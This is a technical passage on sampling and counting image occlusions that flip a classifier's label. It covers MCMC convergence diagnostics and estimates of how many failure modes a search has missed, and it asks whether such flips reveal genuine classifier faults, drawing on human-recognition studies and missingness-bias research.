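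### The usual diagnostics

The acceptance rate is the share of proposed moves that the chain accepts. If it is very low, the chain stays at the same occlusion for long stretches. If it is very high, the steps may be so small that the chain covers little ground. In one of Roy's examples, a chain with the software's default settings accepted only 11% of its moves and explored slowly. Tuning it to accept about 40% helped, but successive samples were still strongly correlated.

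Autocorrelation measures that correlation directly. For a quantity such as the occluded area, ρ_t is the correlation between its value at one step and its value t steps later. The effective sample size (ESS) converts N correlated samples into the number of independent ones that would estimate the quantity's average equally well:

ESS = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)).

If ρ_t is 0.9^t, the denominator is 19, so 1,000 steps are worth about 53 independent draws.

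The R-hat statistic compares several chains. In the form that Margossian and Gelman (2023) give in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, it is

R̂ = √((N − 1)/N + B/W),

where N is the number of samples per chain, B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. When the chains agree, B is small and R-hat is close to 1.

Suppose four chains each move a small box over a face for 1,000 steps, and within each chain the box's vertical position has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If two chains stay around row 80 and two around row 120, B (the variance of the chains' averages) is 533, W (the average variance within a chain) is 25, and R-hat is 4.7. If all four stay around row 120 and their averages differ by a fraction of a pixel, R-hat is 1.00.

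### Current recommendations

*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. They found that R-hat can fall below the older threshold of 1.1 well before a chain converges. Their version of R-hat splits each chain in half, so that if a chain is still drifting, its two halves differ. It also replaces the values with their ranks, and repeats the calculation on each value's distance from the median to detect chains that have the same centre but different spreads.

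These thresholds are still current. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey, repeats the 1.01 limit, and *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026) requires an ESS of 400 for both the bulk and the tails of the distribution. *GIGA-Lens 2.0* (2026), which models gravitational lenses, still uses the older limit of 1.1. *NFDiag* (2026) warns that a threshold that works with few coordinates may not guarantee the same degree of convergence with many. This could matter more for twenty coloured bars, which have more coordinates, than for three black rectangles.

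The ESS needed also depends on the purpose. If 30% of the sampled flips lead to "crow", the standard error of that share is 2.3 percentage points with an ESS of 400 and 4.6 with an ESS of 100. Margossian and Gelman point out that making a rough estimate can take fewer samples than checking it. In their model of an influenza outbreak, 40 draws estimated the recovery time well enough for medical purposes. But across five such runs, R-hat ranged from 0.95 to 1.22, which was too noisy to show whether the chains had converged.

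Short chains are attractive for occlusions because a graphics card can classify hundreds of occluded images at once, advancing hundreds of chains together. Margossian and colleagues (2021) designed *Nested R̂* for running many short chains. It groups chains that share a starting point and compares the groups' averages. Averaging over a group removes much of the noise, so a large difference between groups suggests that the starting points still affect the samples.

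### What to monitor for occlusions

R-hat and ESS apply to one number at a time, so the researcher has to choose which numbers to follow. For occlusions, useful ones are the occluded area, the horizontal and vertical centre of the covered pixels, and the margin between the best rival label and the original one. The new label is categorical, so one can record a 1 whenever it is "crow" and a 0 otherwise, and do the same for each common label. *Convergence diagnostics for MCMC draws of a categorical variable* (2017) develops tests for such data. If a label appears in none of the draws or in all of them, R-hat is zero divided by zero. This shouldn't count as agreement, because the chains may be stuck.

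Checking convergence on the rectangles' coordinates can give false alarms. Because the order of the rectangles is arbitrary, "left edge of rectangle 1" may differ between two chains that cover the same pixels. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, found the same effect in a model of how a drug spreads through the body. Swapping two of the model's compartments leaves its predictions unchanged. R-hat was between 8 and 18 for the four exchange rates of those compartments, and about 1.00 for every other quantity.

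One well-behaved quantity isn't enough to show convergence either. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis also sampled a distribution with two separate peaks that differ only in their horizontal position. R-hat was 5.7 for the horizontal coordinate but 1.000 for the vertical one, so checking only the vertical coordinate would have missed the problem.

*The Traceplot Thickens* (2024) extends the ordinary convergence diagnostics to unusual search spaces, such as sets of hidden regions. It uses a distance between states to turn each chain into a series of single numbers, then applies the diagnostics to those series. For occlusions, the distance could be the number of pixels covered by one occlusion but not the other.

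### How long it takes to get from AC to BC

The four-region image is small enough for us to calculate convergence exactly. The chain described earlier moves among the image's flips by covering or uncovering one region at a time, and each covered region has weight w.

To get from AC to BC, it has to pass through ABC. It covers B with probability w/4 at each step, so this takes 4/w steps on average. From ABC, it uncovers A or B with equal probability, after two steps on average. Half the time it therefore returns to AC and has to start again. If H is the average number of steps from AC to BC, then

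H = 4/w + 2 + H/2, which gives H = 8/w + 4.

Region D does not affect the crossing, so BC here includes BCD. The crossing takes an average of 84 steps at w = 0.1 and 804 at w = 0.01, so the stronger preference for small occlusions makes it nearly ten times as slow.

The autocorrelation also has an exact formula for a score that is +1 when A is covered and B isn't, −1 when B is covered and A isn't, and 0 when both are. The correlation between scores t steps apart is (1 − w/4)^t, so the chain needs 8/w − 1 steps for each independent draw of the failure mode. The table compares this number with the one for the occluded area in the same chain.

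| | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps from AC to BC | 84 | 804 |
| Acceptance rate | 9% | 1% |
| Steps from AC until the total variation distance is below 0.01 | about 155 | about 1,560 |
| ESS of the occluded area after 1,000 steps | 198 | 179 |
| ESS of the failure mode after 1,000 steps | 13 | 1.3 |

After 1,000 steps at w = 0.01, the area looks reasonably well sampled, but the chain has produced barely more than one independent draw of the failure mode. Reaching an ESS of 400 for the failure mode would take about 320,000 steps. The problem doesn't show up in the area because AC and BC are the same size.

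Adding a different kind of move helps far more than running the chain longer. Suppose that half of the time the chain instead proposes to swap a randomly chosen covered region with a visible one. Swapping A for B changes AC directly to BC without increasing the area, so the chain always accepts it. The crossing then takes about eight steps at either value of w. With rectangles, the equivalent move would put a whole rectangle in a random place without changing its size.

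The same obstacle can be much worse in larger problems. Noble, Grenioux and colleagues (2024) write in *Learned Reference-based Diffusion Sampling for Multi-modal Distributions* that the time a chain needs rises dramatically with the height of the barrier between modes. They add that sampling remains hard even when the modes' locations are known, because the chain must also visit each one in the right proportion. Tempering lowers the barriers, but the modes' relative weights can change greatly as the target flattens, which makes the final proportions hard to recover.

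### When all the chains agree and are wrong

R-hat compares the chains only with each other, so it can't detect a failure mode that none of them has visited. The four chains with boxes around row 120 had an R-hat of 1.00, and it would have been the same even if half of the target's probability lay around row 80.

Roy demonstrates this on a two-dimensional distribution with six modes. He started four chains in the same mode and ran each for 30,000 steps. R-hat fell below 1.1 within 3,000 steps. Each chain had an ESS above 400 and passed two other standard tests, which look for drift within a chain. Yet the chains had missed about 88% of the target. When Roy started two of the chains in a different mode, plots of the samples immediately showed that the two pairs differed.

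The 88% comes from comparing the samples with the target distribution itself. This check requires numerical integration over the whole space, which is practical only in a few dimensions. For three rectangles, a similar check would be possible on the coarse grid with corners on every 32nd pixel, but passing it would not guarantee that the chain also works at full resolution.

The usual precaution is to start the chains far apart. Margossian and Gelman suggest drawing the starting points from the prior and discarding roughly the first half of each chain. Drawing from the prior is harder when the target includes only flips, because each chain has to start at a flip. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, use reinforcement learning to find a highly probable failure and start there, which shortens the wait before the samples become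 useful. But if every chain started from the same failure, comparing them would reveal little about other modes. Starting from flips found by separate random searches would be safer if those searches don't all end in the same place.

When well-separated chains disagree, comparing them can suggest how many modes they have found. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis compute R-hat for every pair of chains and link the pairs that score below 1.05. Chains linked directly or through others form a group that has probably explored the same mode. On their two-peaked distribution, eight chains split into groups of five and three, although the peaks had equal weight. Vehtari and colleagues found that when chains are stuck in separate modes, their version of the ESS, computed from all chains, is close to the number of modes found, whereas an ESS computed from one chain can be far too high.

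A chain that links to no other may have found a mode that no other chain found, or it may be moving poorly. If n chains each land in one of M equally likely modes, the expected number that are alone in their mode is n(1 − 1/M)^(n−1). With five modes, this is 1.7 for eight chains and 0.3 for twenty.

Published work on sampling system failures often omits these checks. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer ran 10 to 30 chains of 1,000 samples on their control systems, and warned that a single chain may stay in one failure mode. They reported how many samples were failures and how widely those failures were spread, but not R-hat or ESS.

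### Was the VGG-Face chain long enough?

Fawzi and Frossard ran their chain for 1,000 steps, with a typical proposed change of 5 pixels per coordinate. Random steps partly cancel out, so the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Even if the chain had accepted every move, a coordinate would typically have shifted by 5 × √1000, or about 158 pixels, which is less than the width of a 224-pixel image. At an acceptance rate of 25%, the shift would be at most about 80 pixels.

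Even on a completely flat target, where the chain rejects only moves that leave the image, it takes roughly 4L²/(π²s²) steps to get one independent draw of a coordinate, where L is the image's width and s is the step size. With L = 224 and s = 5, that is about 810 steps, so the effective sample size of the whole run is little more than one for each coordinate. Separate failure modes would probably reduce it further.

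The main text doesn't report an acceptance rate, R-hat or ESS for this run, or whether each face had more than one chain. Fawzi and Frossard checked their sampler visually on an easier problem, where they only shifted a handwritten digit horizontally and vertically. They mapped the target distribution over all shifts, and the samples fell in its high-probability areas. But a chain has far less space to explore with two coordinates than with twelve.

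The face samples prove that failures exist, but they can't show how common each kind is. Boxes over the nose, for instance, could appear often simply because the chain started nearby and didn't run long enough to move away.

Today, a run long enough to reach an ESS of 400 on the flat target would take about 33 seconds per face, or 325,000 steps at 10,000 queries a second. With moves of 20 pixels, it would need only a sixteenth as many steps, if the chain still accepted most moves. A real face could need many more steps, so it would be better to run several chains from different starting points until R-hat and the ESS are acceptable for the area, position, margin and new label.

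## How much of the failure set has been found?

A sampler can return hundreds of flips and still miss part of the failure set. How much it has found depends on what one counts. Suppose a black square of fixed size flips the label of a dog photograph at 2,000 positions, all equally likely under the occlusion prior. The positions form three failure modes, and the sampler returns 1,000 flips.

| Failure mode | Flipping positions | Share of the failure probability | Share of the sampler's flips |
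|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 1,500 | 75% | 50% |
| Ear | 480 | 24% | 50% |
| Collar | 20 | 1% | 0% |

The sampler has found two of the three modes, or 67%, and those two account for 99% of the failure probability. But the samples don't follow the true distribution closely. The total variation distance between the last two columns is 0.26, where 0 would be a perfect match. The missed mode, the collar, matters to someone repairing the classifier but matters little for estimating how often new kinds of failure will turn up. The total variation distance matters only for claims about how common each mode is.

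### Checking a sampler against a complete list

In a small search space, one can list every flip and see how many of them a sampler finds. A test with a 50-pixel black square could run like this:

1. Choose 100 images that the classifier labels correctly, and run it on all 30,625 positions of the square for each image. At 10,000 queries a second, this takes about five minutes.
2. Record every flip and its new label. Put two flips in the same mode if their positions are one pixel apart and they lead to the same label, or if a chain of such neighbours connects them.
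3. Run the sampler on each image with a fixed number of queries and several random seeds, without giving it the list.
4. Compute its recall, which is the share of flipping positions it found, then the share of modes it found. Compare how often it visited each mode with the mode's true share.

A Markov chain also queries positions that it then rejects. If one of these flips the label, it counts towards recall but not towards the comparison of frequencies, because the chain never moved there.

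Recall needs a baseline. Trying 3,000 of the 30,625 positions at random, without repeats, finds about 10% of the flips on average, so a search with that many queries should do better. A perfect sampler won't reach 100% quickly either, because it often draws the same position twice. If there are K equally likely types, n independent draws find an average of

K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

of them, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains. With 2,000 flipping positions, 1,000 independent flips include about 787 different ones, a recall of 39%. Reaching 95% takes about 6,000. Whole modes are much easier to find. The chance that 1,000 independent flips all miss the collar is only about 1 in 23,000, so the sampler in the table almost certainly has a fault.

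PatchMap already contains results for textured patches on a grid of positions. For three black rectangles, one could list all the label flips on a coarse grid, with corners on every 32nd pixel. Poor recall on that grid would be a clear warning.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, measured recall against a different kind of complete list. They had photographs of images on a screen or on paper, so they knew which images each of 44 classifiers got wrong once photographed. They asked how many of those failures a tester would find by checking only a fifth of the images. They corrupted each image digitally in several ways and chose the fifth whose correct labels had the lowest average probability. Under mild conditions, this found 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. Choosing by the classifier's confidence in the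 original image found 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would find 20%.

These failures are images in a fixed pool, but the same measure would work for occlusions of one image. One could rank the 30,625 positions of a square by how much of the object each covers, test the top fifth, and see what share of the flips that fifth contains.

### Comparing two sets of samples

When the search space is too large to list in full, a long run of plain random sampling can still supply a set of true failures to compare with those the sampler found. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduces two scores for this kind of comparison, originally to check whether generated images look like real ones and are as varied.

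Let there be N true failures and M from the sampler. Around each true failure, draw a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other true failures. The balls are small where failures are common and large where they are rare. Then

coverage score = (number of balls that contain at least one of the sampler's failures) / N,

density score = (total number of balls that contain each of the sampler's failures, added up) / (kM).

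An older score, also called recall, draws the balls around the generated samples instead. A few samples far from all the others then get very large balls and seem to cover a lot.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected density score is exactly 1. The expected coverage score is

1 − [(N − 1)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)…(M + N − k)],

which approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ when both sets are large and equal in size. For k = 5, a perfect sampler therefore scores about 0.969. The sizes matter a lot. With 1,000 true failures but only 100 from the sampler, even a perfect sampler scores just 0.38, so two samplers need the same number of samples for a fair comparison.

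The density score can exceed 1. A sampler that returns the same occlusion 1,000 times may get a high density score if that occlusion lies among many true failures, but its coverage score will be close to 0.

The coverage score weights each mode by its share of the true failures, so it does not measure the share of modes found. Missing a mode that holds 1% of the failure probability lowers the score by about 0.01. With k = 5, the score may not fall at all if the missed mode contains only five of the 1,000 true failures. Each of those five has only four neighbours in its own mode, so its ball must extend to another mode, where it may well contain some of the sampler's failures.

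Both scores also need a distance between occlusions. For a single square, the distance between centres is better than a count of the pixels that only one of the two occlusions covers, because that count has the same weakness as the Dice coefficient when the occlusions don't overlap.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested these two scores and several others on fourteen simple problems with known answers. One problem removed nine of ten modes, either one at a time or all together. In another, two distributions differed in one dimension and matched in many others, which could easily happen with occlusions made of many bars. Every score failed many of the checks. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes modified versions of both scores to address such failures. *CADMA* (2026) argues that a single score can't show what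 kind of variety is missing, and adds separate scores for mode dropping and mode collapse. For occlusions, it would be sensible to try any of these scores first on a space small enough to list.

### A test on control systems

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* used the density and coverage scores to compare three ways of sampling failures. The tests were a two-dimensional example and four simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum, driving through an intersection, landing a spacecraft, and pulling an F-16 out of a dive. None involved image classification.

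The paper's own method, DiFS, trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into samples from a chosen distribution. Here the samples are disturbances, such as a series of sensor errors. DiFS starts with ordinary disturbances and measures how close each brings the system to failure. It trains the model to generate disturbances of a specified severity, samples with a higher severity specified, and retrains the model on the most severe disturbances so far. The severity threshold rises each round until it reaches failure, much as the levels do in multilevel splitting.

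One competing method, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly fits a simple distribution (in this test, a mixture of two Gaussians) to the worst samples so far. The other, adaptive stress testing, trains a reinforcement-learning agent to cause the most likely failure.

The researchers drew 1,000 failures from each method and compared them with 1,000 true failures found by random sampling. DiFS had the best density and coverage scores (k = 5) on every problem. The other two methods scored below 0.5 on coverage for the two-dimensional example, the pendulum and the lander, all of which have more than one failure mode.

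A method that finds only one of two equally likely modes, such as a pendulum falling left but not right, would be expected to score just under 0.5. A method that reaches both modes but explores only a small part of each could score just as low. The cross-entropy method scored below 0.5 on the two-dimensional example, even though it had two bell curves, enough for one per mode. DiFS scored 0.84 on the same example, which is good but below the 0.969 expected from a perfect sampler.

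On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures at a high rate but covered the failure distribution poorly.

Collecting the true failures for the lander took two billion simulations and 520 days of sampling time. (The figures for the two-dimensional example are inconsistent. Its failure region has a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the value in the paper, so the ten million samples listed would give about 36 failures rather than 1,000.) Occlusions are much faster to test. If one random occlusion in 10,000 flips the label, collecting 1,000 true flips takes about 17 minutes at 10,000 queries a second. If one in a million does, it takes 28 hours.

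### Estimating what is missing from the sample itself

Without a list or a separate set of true failures, the sample can still give an estimate of what it lacks. Suppose someone draws occlusions from the prior, keeps the first 200 that flip the label and sorts them into groups. Six groups contain only one flip. The Good–Turing estimate of the failure probability in groups not yet seen is

f₁ / n = 6 / 200 = 3%,

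where f₁ is the number of groups seen exactly once and n is the number of flips. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War.

This works because the flips are independent draws, so any one of them can be treated as a new flip drawn after the other 199. It would have been a discovery if none of the others were in its group. That is true of only the six flips that are alone in their groups, so 6/200 estimates the chance that a new flip would be a discovery.

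The estimate is rough for a sample of this size. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, shows that its mean squared error is approximately

[2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)] / n,

where f₂ is the number of groups seen twice, and both counts stand for their expected values. If four groups appeared twice, the typical error is about 1.9 percentage points. In the worst case for 200 draws, it is about 5.5 points.

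The 3% is a share of the failure probability, not of the groups. The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound of roughly f₁²/(2f₂) on the number of unseen groups, which here is 36/8 = 4.5. If the 200 flips fell into 20 groups, the sample would have found at most about 82% of all groups, even though the groups it found hold about 97% of the failure probability.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimates from ecology to software testing. A fuzzer tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, and each path through the software counts as a species. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-reading library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths. Of these, 447 had appeared once and 70 twice, so the next input had an estimated chance of 7 in a million of taking a new path. By the Chao1 estimate, AFL had found 78% of the paths it could reach.

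After a day, the same calculation gave 98%, which implied a total of about 5,200 paths. But AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the true share after one day was at most about 94%. Böhme describes Chao1 as a lower bound on the total, so the percentage found is an upper estimate.

Böhme also uses the Good–Turing estimate when a fuzzer has found no errors. Any input that causes an error must then belong to an unseen group, so the probability of an error is at most the probability of drawing an input from an unseen group. For occlusions drawn independently from the prior, the zero-failure bound of about 3/n limits the probability of an error more directly, without any grouping.

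### How a low estimate can mislead

Böhme assumes that the number of rarer groups still unseen can be estimated from the rarest groups in a sample. This is reasonable for thousands of program paths whose frequencies tail off gradually, but it may not hold for an image with three failure modes.

If 200 independent flips are drawn from the dog photograph, there is a 13% chance that none of them covers the collar. The muzzle and ear will each have dozens of flips, so no group appears exactly once and the Good–Turing estimate is 0, although 1% of the failure probability is missing. In another 27% of samples, the collar appears once and the estimate is 0.5%, although nothing is missing. The estimate is almost exactly right when averaged over many samples, but in any single sample it can be positive only if the collar has been found. An estimate of 0 should therefore come with an upper limit. With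 200 draws, any particular mode that holds more than about 1.5% of the failure probability would have appeared with at least 95% probability.

The error is more serious when the samples come from a Markov chain. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, analyse a chain that usually stays where it is and occasionally jumps to a randomly drawn state. Suppose there are 100 equally likely failure modes and the chain redraws its mode at random in 2% of its steps. After 1,000 steps it has visited about 19 modes, so about 81% of the failure probability is missing. But it has stayed in nearly every mode it visited for many steps, so hardly any mode appears only once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing probability averages less than 0.1%.

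Pananjady and colleagues correct for correlation between nearby samples by leaving out a window of steps around each sample, instead of the sample alone, and checking whether its group appears anywhere else in the chain. The window must be much longer than the chain's mixing time. It is simpler to keep only samples that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. Neither method helps if the chain has never left its first mode, so convergence should be checked on several chains first.

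Searches that learn as they go break a different assumption, that the probability of finding each group stays the same throughout the run. Böhme's first tests still found the estimates reasonably accurate for AFL. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, concluded that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. Someone who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed a run many times longer. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that retrain on their own discoveries. For these systems, the Good–Turing estimate measures only what one batch has missed under the current version of the system, and is a poor guide to what all the batches together have missed. A system that keeps reinforcing its early finds may also stop producing anything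 else, which would make its batches look complete.

In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test a proposed rule for when these estimates become reliable. The rule is to wait until as many groups have appeared once as have appeared twice. From then on, the number seen once should be at least as large as the number still unseen. This has been proved for equally likely groups, where the two counts become equal after about two draws per group, with 86% of the groups found. The rule can fail when groups are not equally likely. In the dog photograph, if a sample misses the collar, no group has appeared once or twice, so the counts are equal at zero while a mode is still missing. Attanayake and colleagues will use artificial programs in which the number of reachable parts is known, much like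 testing an occlusion sampler on a space small enough to list.

Independent restarts of a search such as *STROKE* satisfy the assumption, as long as no run uses another's results. If 200 restarts on one image find six groups exactly once each, the chance that the next restart finds a new group is about 3%. But this estimate depends on how often the search reaches each mode, so a mode it almost never reaches barely affects the estimate, however common that mode is among random flips.

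### The answer depends on the groups

In the earlier bird photograph, 100 minimal occlusions change the label, each covering one head patch and one wing patch. If someone draws 200 of them at random and treats each pair of patches as its own group, about 27 pairs will appear once, and the Good–Turing estimate is about 13.5%. If the groups are the two new labels, "crow" and "kite", both appear many times and the estimate is 0. With rectangles placed to the nearest pixel, nearly every flip in a sample is unique, so grouping by exact pixels would give an estimate close to 100%. Because the estimate depends on the grouping, one should choose the grouping before looking at the sample and report it with the estimate.

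Grouping by object part raises another problem, because one occlusion can cover several parts. Suppose one large occlusion out of 200 is the only one to touch the tail, a foot and the branch. The usual formula divides the three parts seen once by 200 and gives 1.5%, although a single draw produced all three. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, count the samples that contain at least one part seen only once, which gives 0.5%. In their invented software example, the usual formula gives a discovery probability of 10.21 after 100 runs, above the maximum possible value of 1, because one long run visits about a thousand new pieces of code. Their count gives 0.03. On real programs, its median error was a fifth of the usual formula's.

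### A fresh sample as a check

One can use a separate sample to measure what any search missed, even an adaptive one. After the search ends, the tester fixes its list of failure modes, draws occlusions independently from the prior, keeps those that flip the label, and counts how many belong to unlisted modes. If 300 occlusions flip the label and none belongs to an unlisted mode, the unlisted modes together hold less than 1% of the failure probability, with 95% confidence.

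Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, this estimate doesn't depend on how the search worked, but it requires flips to be common enough to collect. If one random occlusion in 10,000 flips the label, collecting 300 flips takes about five minutes at 10,000 queries a second. If only one in a billion does, it takes almost a year.

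## When does a flipped label show a fault in the classifier?

A flipped label can show a fault that the occlusion brought out only if the classifier's original label was right and its new one is wrong. If a person can still see what the covered image shows, such a flip means that the classifier is at fault. In their 2026 study of photographed images, Wei and colleagues call a change from right to wrong a harmful flip, a change from wrong to right a correction, and a change between two wrong labels a changed error.

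A change in accuracy doesn't show how many labels flipped or how many became wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. An occlusion makes 10 of the correct labels wrong, corrects 6 of the wrong ones, and changes 5 others from one wrong label to another. Accuracy drops by only 4 points, although 21 labels flip, 10 of them from correct to wrong.

### Can a person still recognise the object?

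A speed-limit sign for 45 differs from one for 35 only in its first digit. If a small box hides that digit, nobody can tell the two signs apart, so a flip from 45 to 35 is reasonable. The classifier should still divide its probability among the limits that end in 5, so giving 99% to "35" would be a fault.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) show a network that labels a 45 sign as 30 when a 7-pixel square with an optimised texture covers about 5% of the image. Hiding one digit doesn't justify that label, because the other digit still rules out 30. A square of the same size makes the network label a stop sign as a yield sign. This flip is a fault, because the square is too small to hide the difference between a stop sign's eight sides and a yield sign's three.

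Faces are harder to judge because covering part of a face can also make it harder for people to recognise. Wu and colleagues note this about their examples, in which the rectangle covers the eyes or the upper lip. The same may be true of the boxes over the nose that flipped VGG-Face's labels, but it would hardly explain why VGG-Face labelled Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn.

It is easier to measure how well people cope with occlusion in general. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to identify animals and objects from 23 classes in photographs where other things in the scene often hid part of the target. They excluded the two people who did worst. The table gives the share of correct answers, using the best version of each network.

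| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| CompositionalNet (designed for occlusion) | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

People misidentified one in five objects that were more than half hidden, so a flip on such an image may well be reasonable. The best network was nearly as accurate as people. Each column covers 184 images, so the gap between people and Swin-B in the last column is only about five images and could be chance. Kassaw and colleagues found a clearer difference when the target was visible only through gaps in a fence or leaves. Networks, especially convolutional ones, then lost much more accuracy than people did.

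*Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) tested 165 people with less time to look. Each person saw two images for 150 milliseconds each, the first with horizontal stripes over about half of it and the second uncovered, and decided whether both showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time when the first image had no stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with stripes in a colour taken from the object, and 85.5% with stripes in a colour from the surrounding scene. Guessing alone would score 50% on this task, so people would get about 87.4% if they recognised three quarters of the objects and guessed the rest. They would probably do better with a longer look.

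Both experiments hid far more than the 2% of the image that searches such as *STROKE* target. Most occlusions of that size probably leave the object clear. But an average over ordinary occlusions doesn't show whether the object is still clear under one chosen by a search, because the search may have found the spot where a tiny box hides the deciding feature.

It is safer to ask people to label the covered images that changed the classifier's label. They shouldn't have seen the uncovered versions, and they should choose between the old label, the new label and a few similar classes. If 20 out of 20 people choose the true label, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of similar people would. The test also needs some uncovered images, since many people can't tell two breeds of terrier apart even when nothing is covered.

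### Did the flip come from the box or from what it hid?

A black box adds a dark shape and sharp edges to an image, and these may cause the flip themselves. If they do, and a person can still recognise the object, the classifier is at fault, and a piece of black tape might cause the same mistake in practice. But the flip doesn't show that the hidden part was important. Researchers therefore need to rule out the box as the cause if they want to know whether a network relies on noses, but not if they only want to know whether it fails.

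Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how large the effect of the box can be. They blacked out more and more 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a flatworm correctly until they covered some of the squares, then labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. When they blacked out a random half of the squares in many images, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which looks rather like a grid of black squares.

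Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. It affected ResNet-50 even when they first blacked out the squares that seemed least relevant to the label. They also ranked the squares by importance using LIME, a standard explanation method. Blacking out the top-ranked squares flipped ResNet-50's labels about as fast as blacking out random ones. When Jain and colleagues built Fong and Vedaldi's masks from the same black squares, the masks did no better than random squares.

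Filling with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. The choice of colour still affected which squares seemed important. With eight different fill colours, LIME's rankings for ResNet-50 agreed hardly more than random rankings would. A blurred fill reduced the bias but didn't remove it. It also let information through, so the researchers could roughly tell what many completely blurred images showed.

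These experiments scattered many small squares over the image, and the bias was weaker with very large squares. A single box makes a much less maze-like pattern, so the label flips it causes may be due less to the fill. The results probably apply more directly to searches that scatter many small shapes, such as *STROKE* with its coloured bars.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner test. They cut the image into patches and turn each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the hidden patches, so the network received no fill. ViT-S then kept its original label on most images even when large parts were missing, and when its label did change, the new one was usually related to the old. Blacking out the pixels also harmed ViT-S much less than it harmed ResNet-50, though deleting the tokens worked best.

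No colour is neutral for every classifier. In the experiment with stripes, older convolutional networks did worst with black and best with colours from the scene, the reverse of the order for people. Most of the transformers followed the human order, but the differences were small, and one, Swin, behaved like the convolutional networks. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) hid parts of cars behind grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. A transformer that had never trained on occluded cars made more mistakes with vegetation and rubble than with plain grey, although the masks hid equal areas. Its attention maps showed that it often focused on the leaves or stones. For this network, a test with grey boxes would underestimate the mistakes caused by a real bush.

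Generated fills avoid the obvious edges, but the generative model may paint a new nose where the old one was. The label may then stay the same even though the classifier depends on noses. The generative model may also add details that belong to another class.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that the bias is more superficial than Jain and colleagues' results suggest. In their main example, a transformer changes its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of a brain scan and the tumour stays visible. They leave the network as it is and correct its raw scores z with

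R(z) = Wz + b,

choosing W and b so that the corrected answer for a masked image matches the network's own answer for the complete image. This removed much of the bias on several medical datasets, often more than retraining did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. If such a simple correction is enough, the network's scores still contain most of the information needed for the right answer.

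Sridhar and colleagues' measure of bias only compares how often each label occurs with and without masking. If half the scans show a tumour and masking swaps every label, the two frequencies stay the same and the measure is zero. They also report that the correction doesn't lower accuracy on masked inputs, which is more relevant here. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W would contain a million numbers and could easily overfit, so they suggest adjusting each class's score separately in such cases.

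Black boxes are more reliable for comparing classifiers than for explaining a single flip. Kassaw and colleagues ranked 14 networks by accuracy under real occlusion and five artificial kinds, including black boxes, white boxes, noise and pasted objects, and found similar rankings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, is 0.91 for objects up to half hidden and 0.84 for those more than half hidden, as calculated from the published test statistics.

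### Repeating a flip with other fills and positions

Since every fill can mislead in its own way, a flip is more convincing if it survives several of them. One could test each flip like this:

1. Choose six fills in advance, such as black, white, grey, the average colour of the surrounding pixels, a blurred copy and generated content.
2. Try each fill at the original position and at the eight positions two pixels away in any direction, including diagonally. That makes 54 versions.
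3. Leave out the version that the search found, because it flips the label by definition, and count how many of the other 53 also do. Record each new label.
4. Put boxes of the same size and fills on parts of the background.

Testing 1,000 flips this way takes 53,000 queries, not counting those for the background boxes, or about five seconds at 10,000 queries a second. Generating the sixth fill will take much longer than running the classifier.

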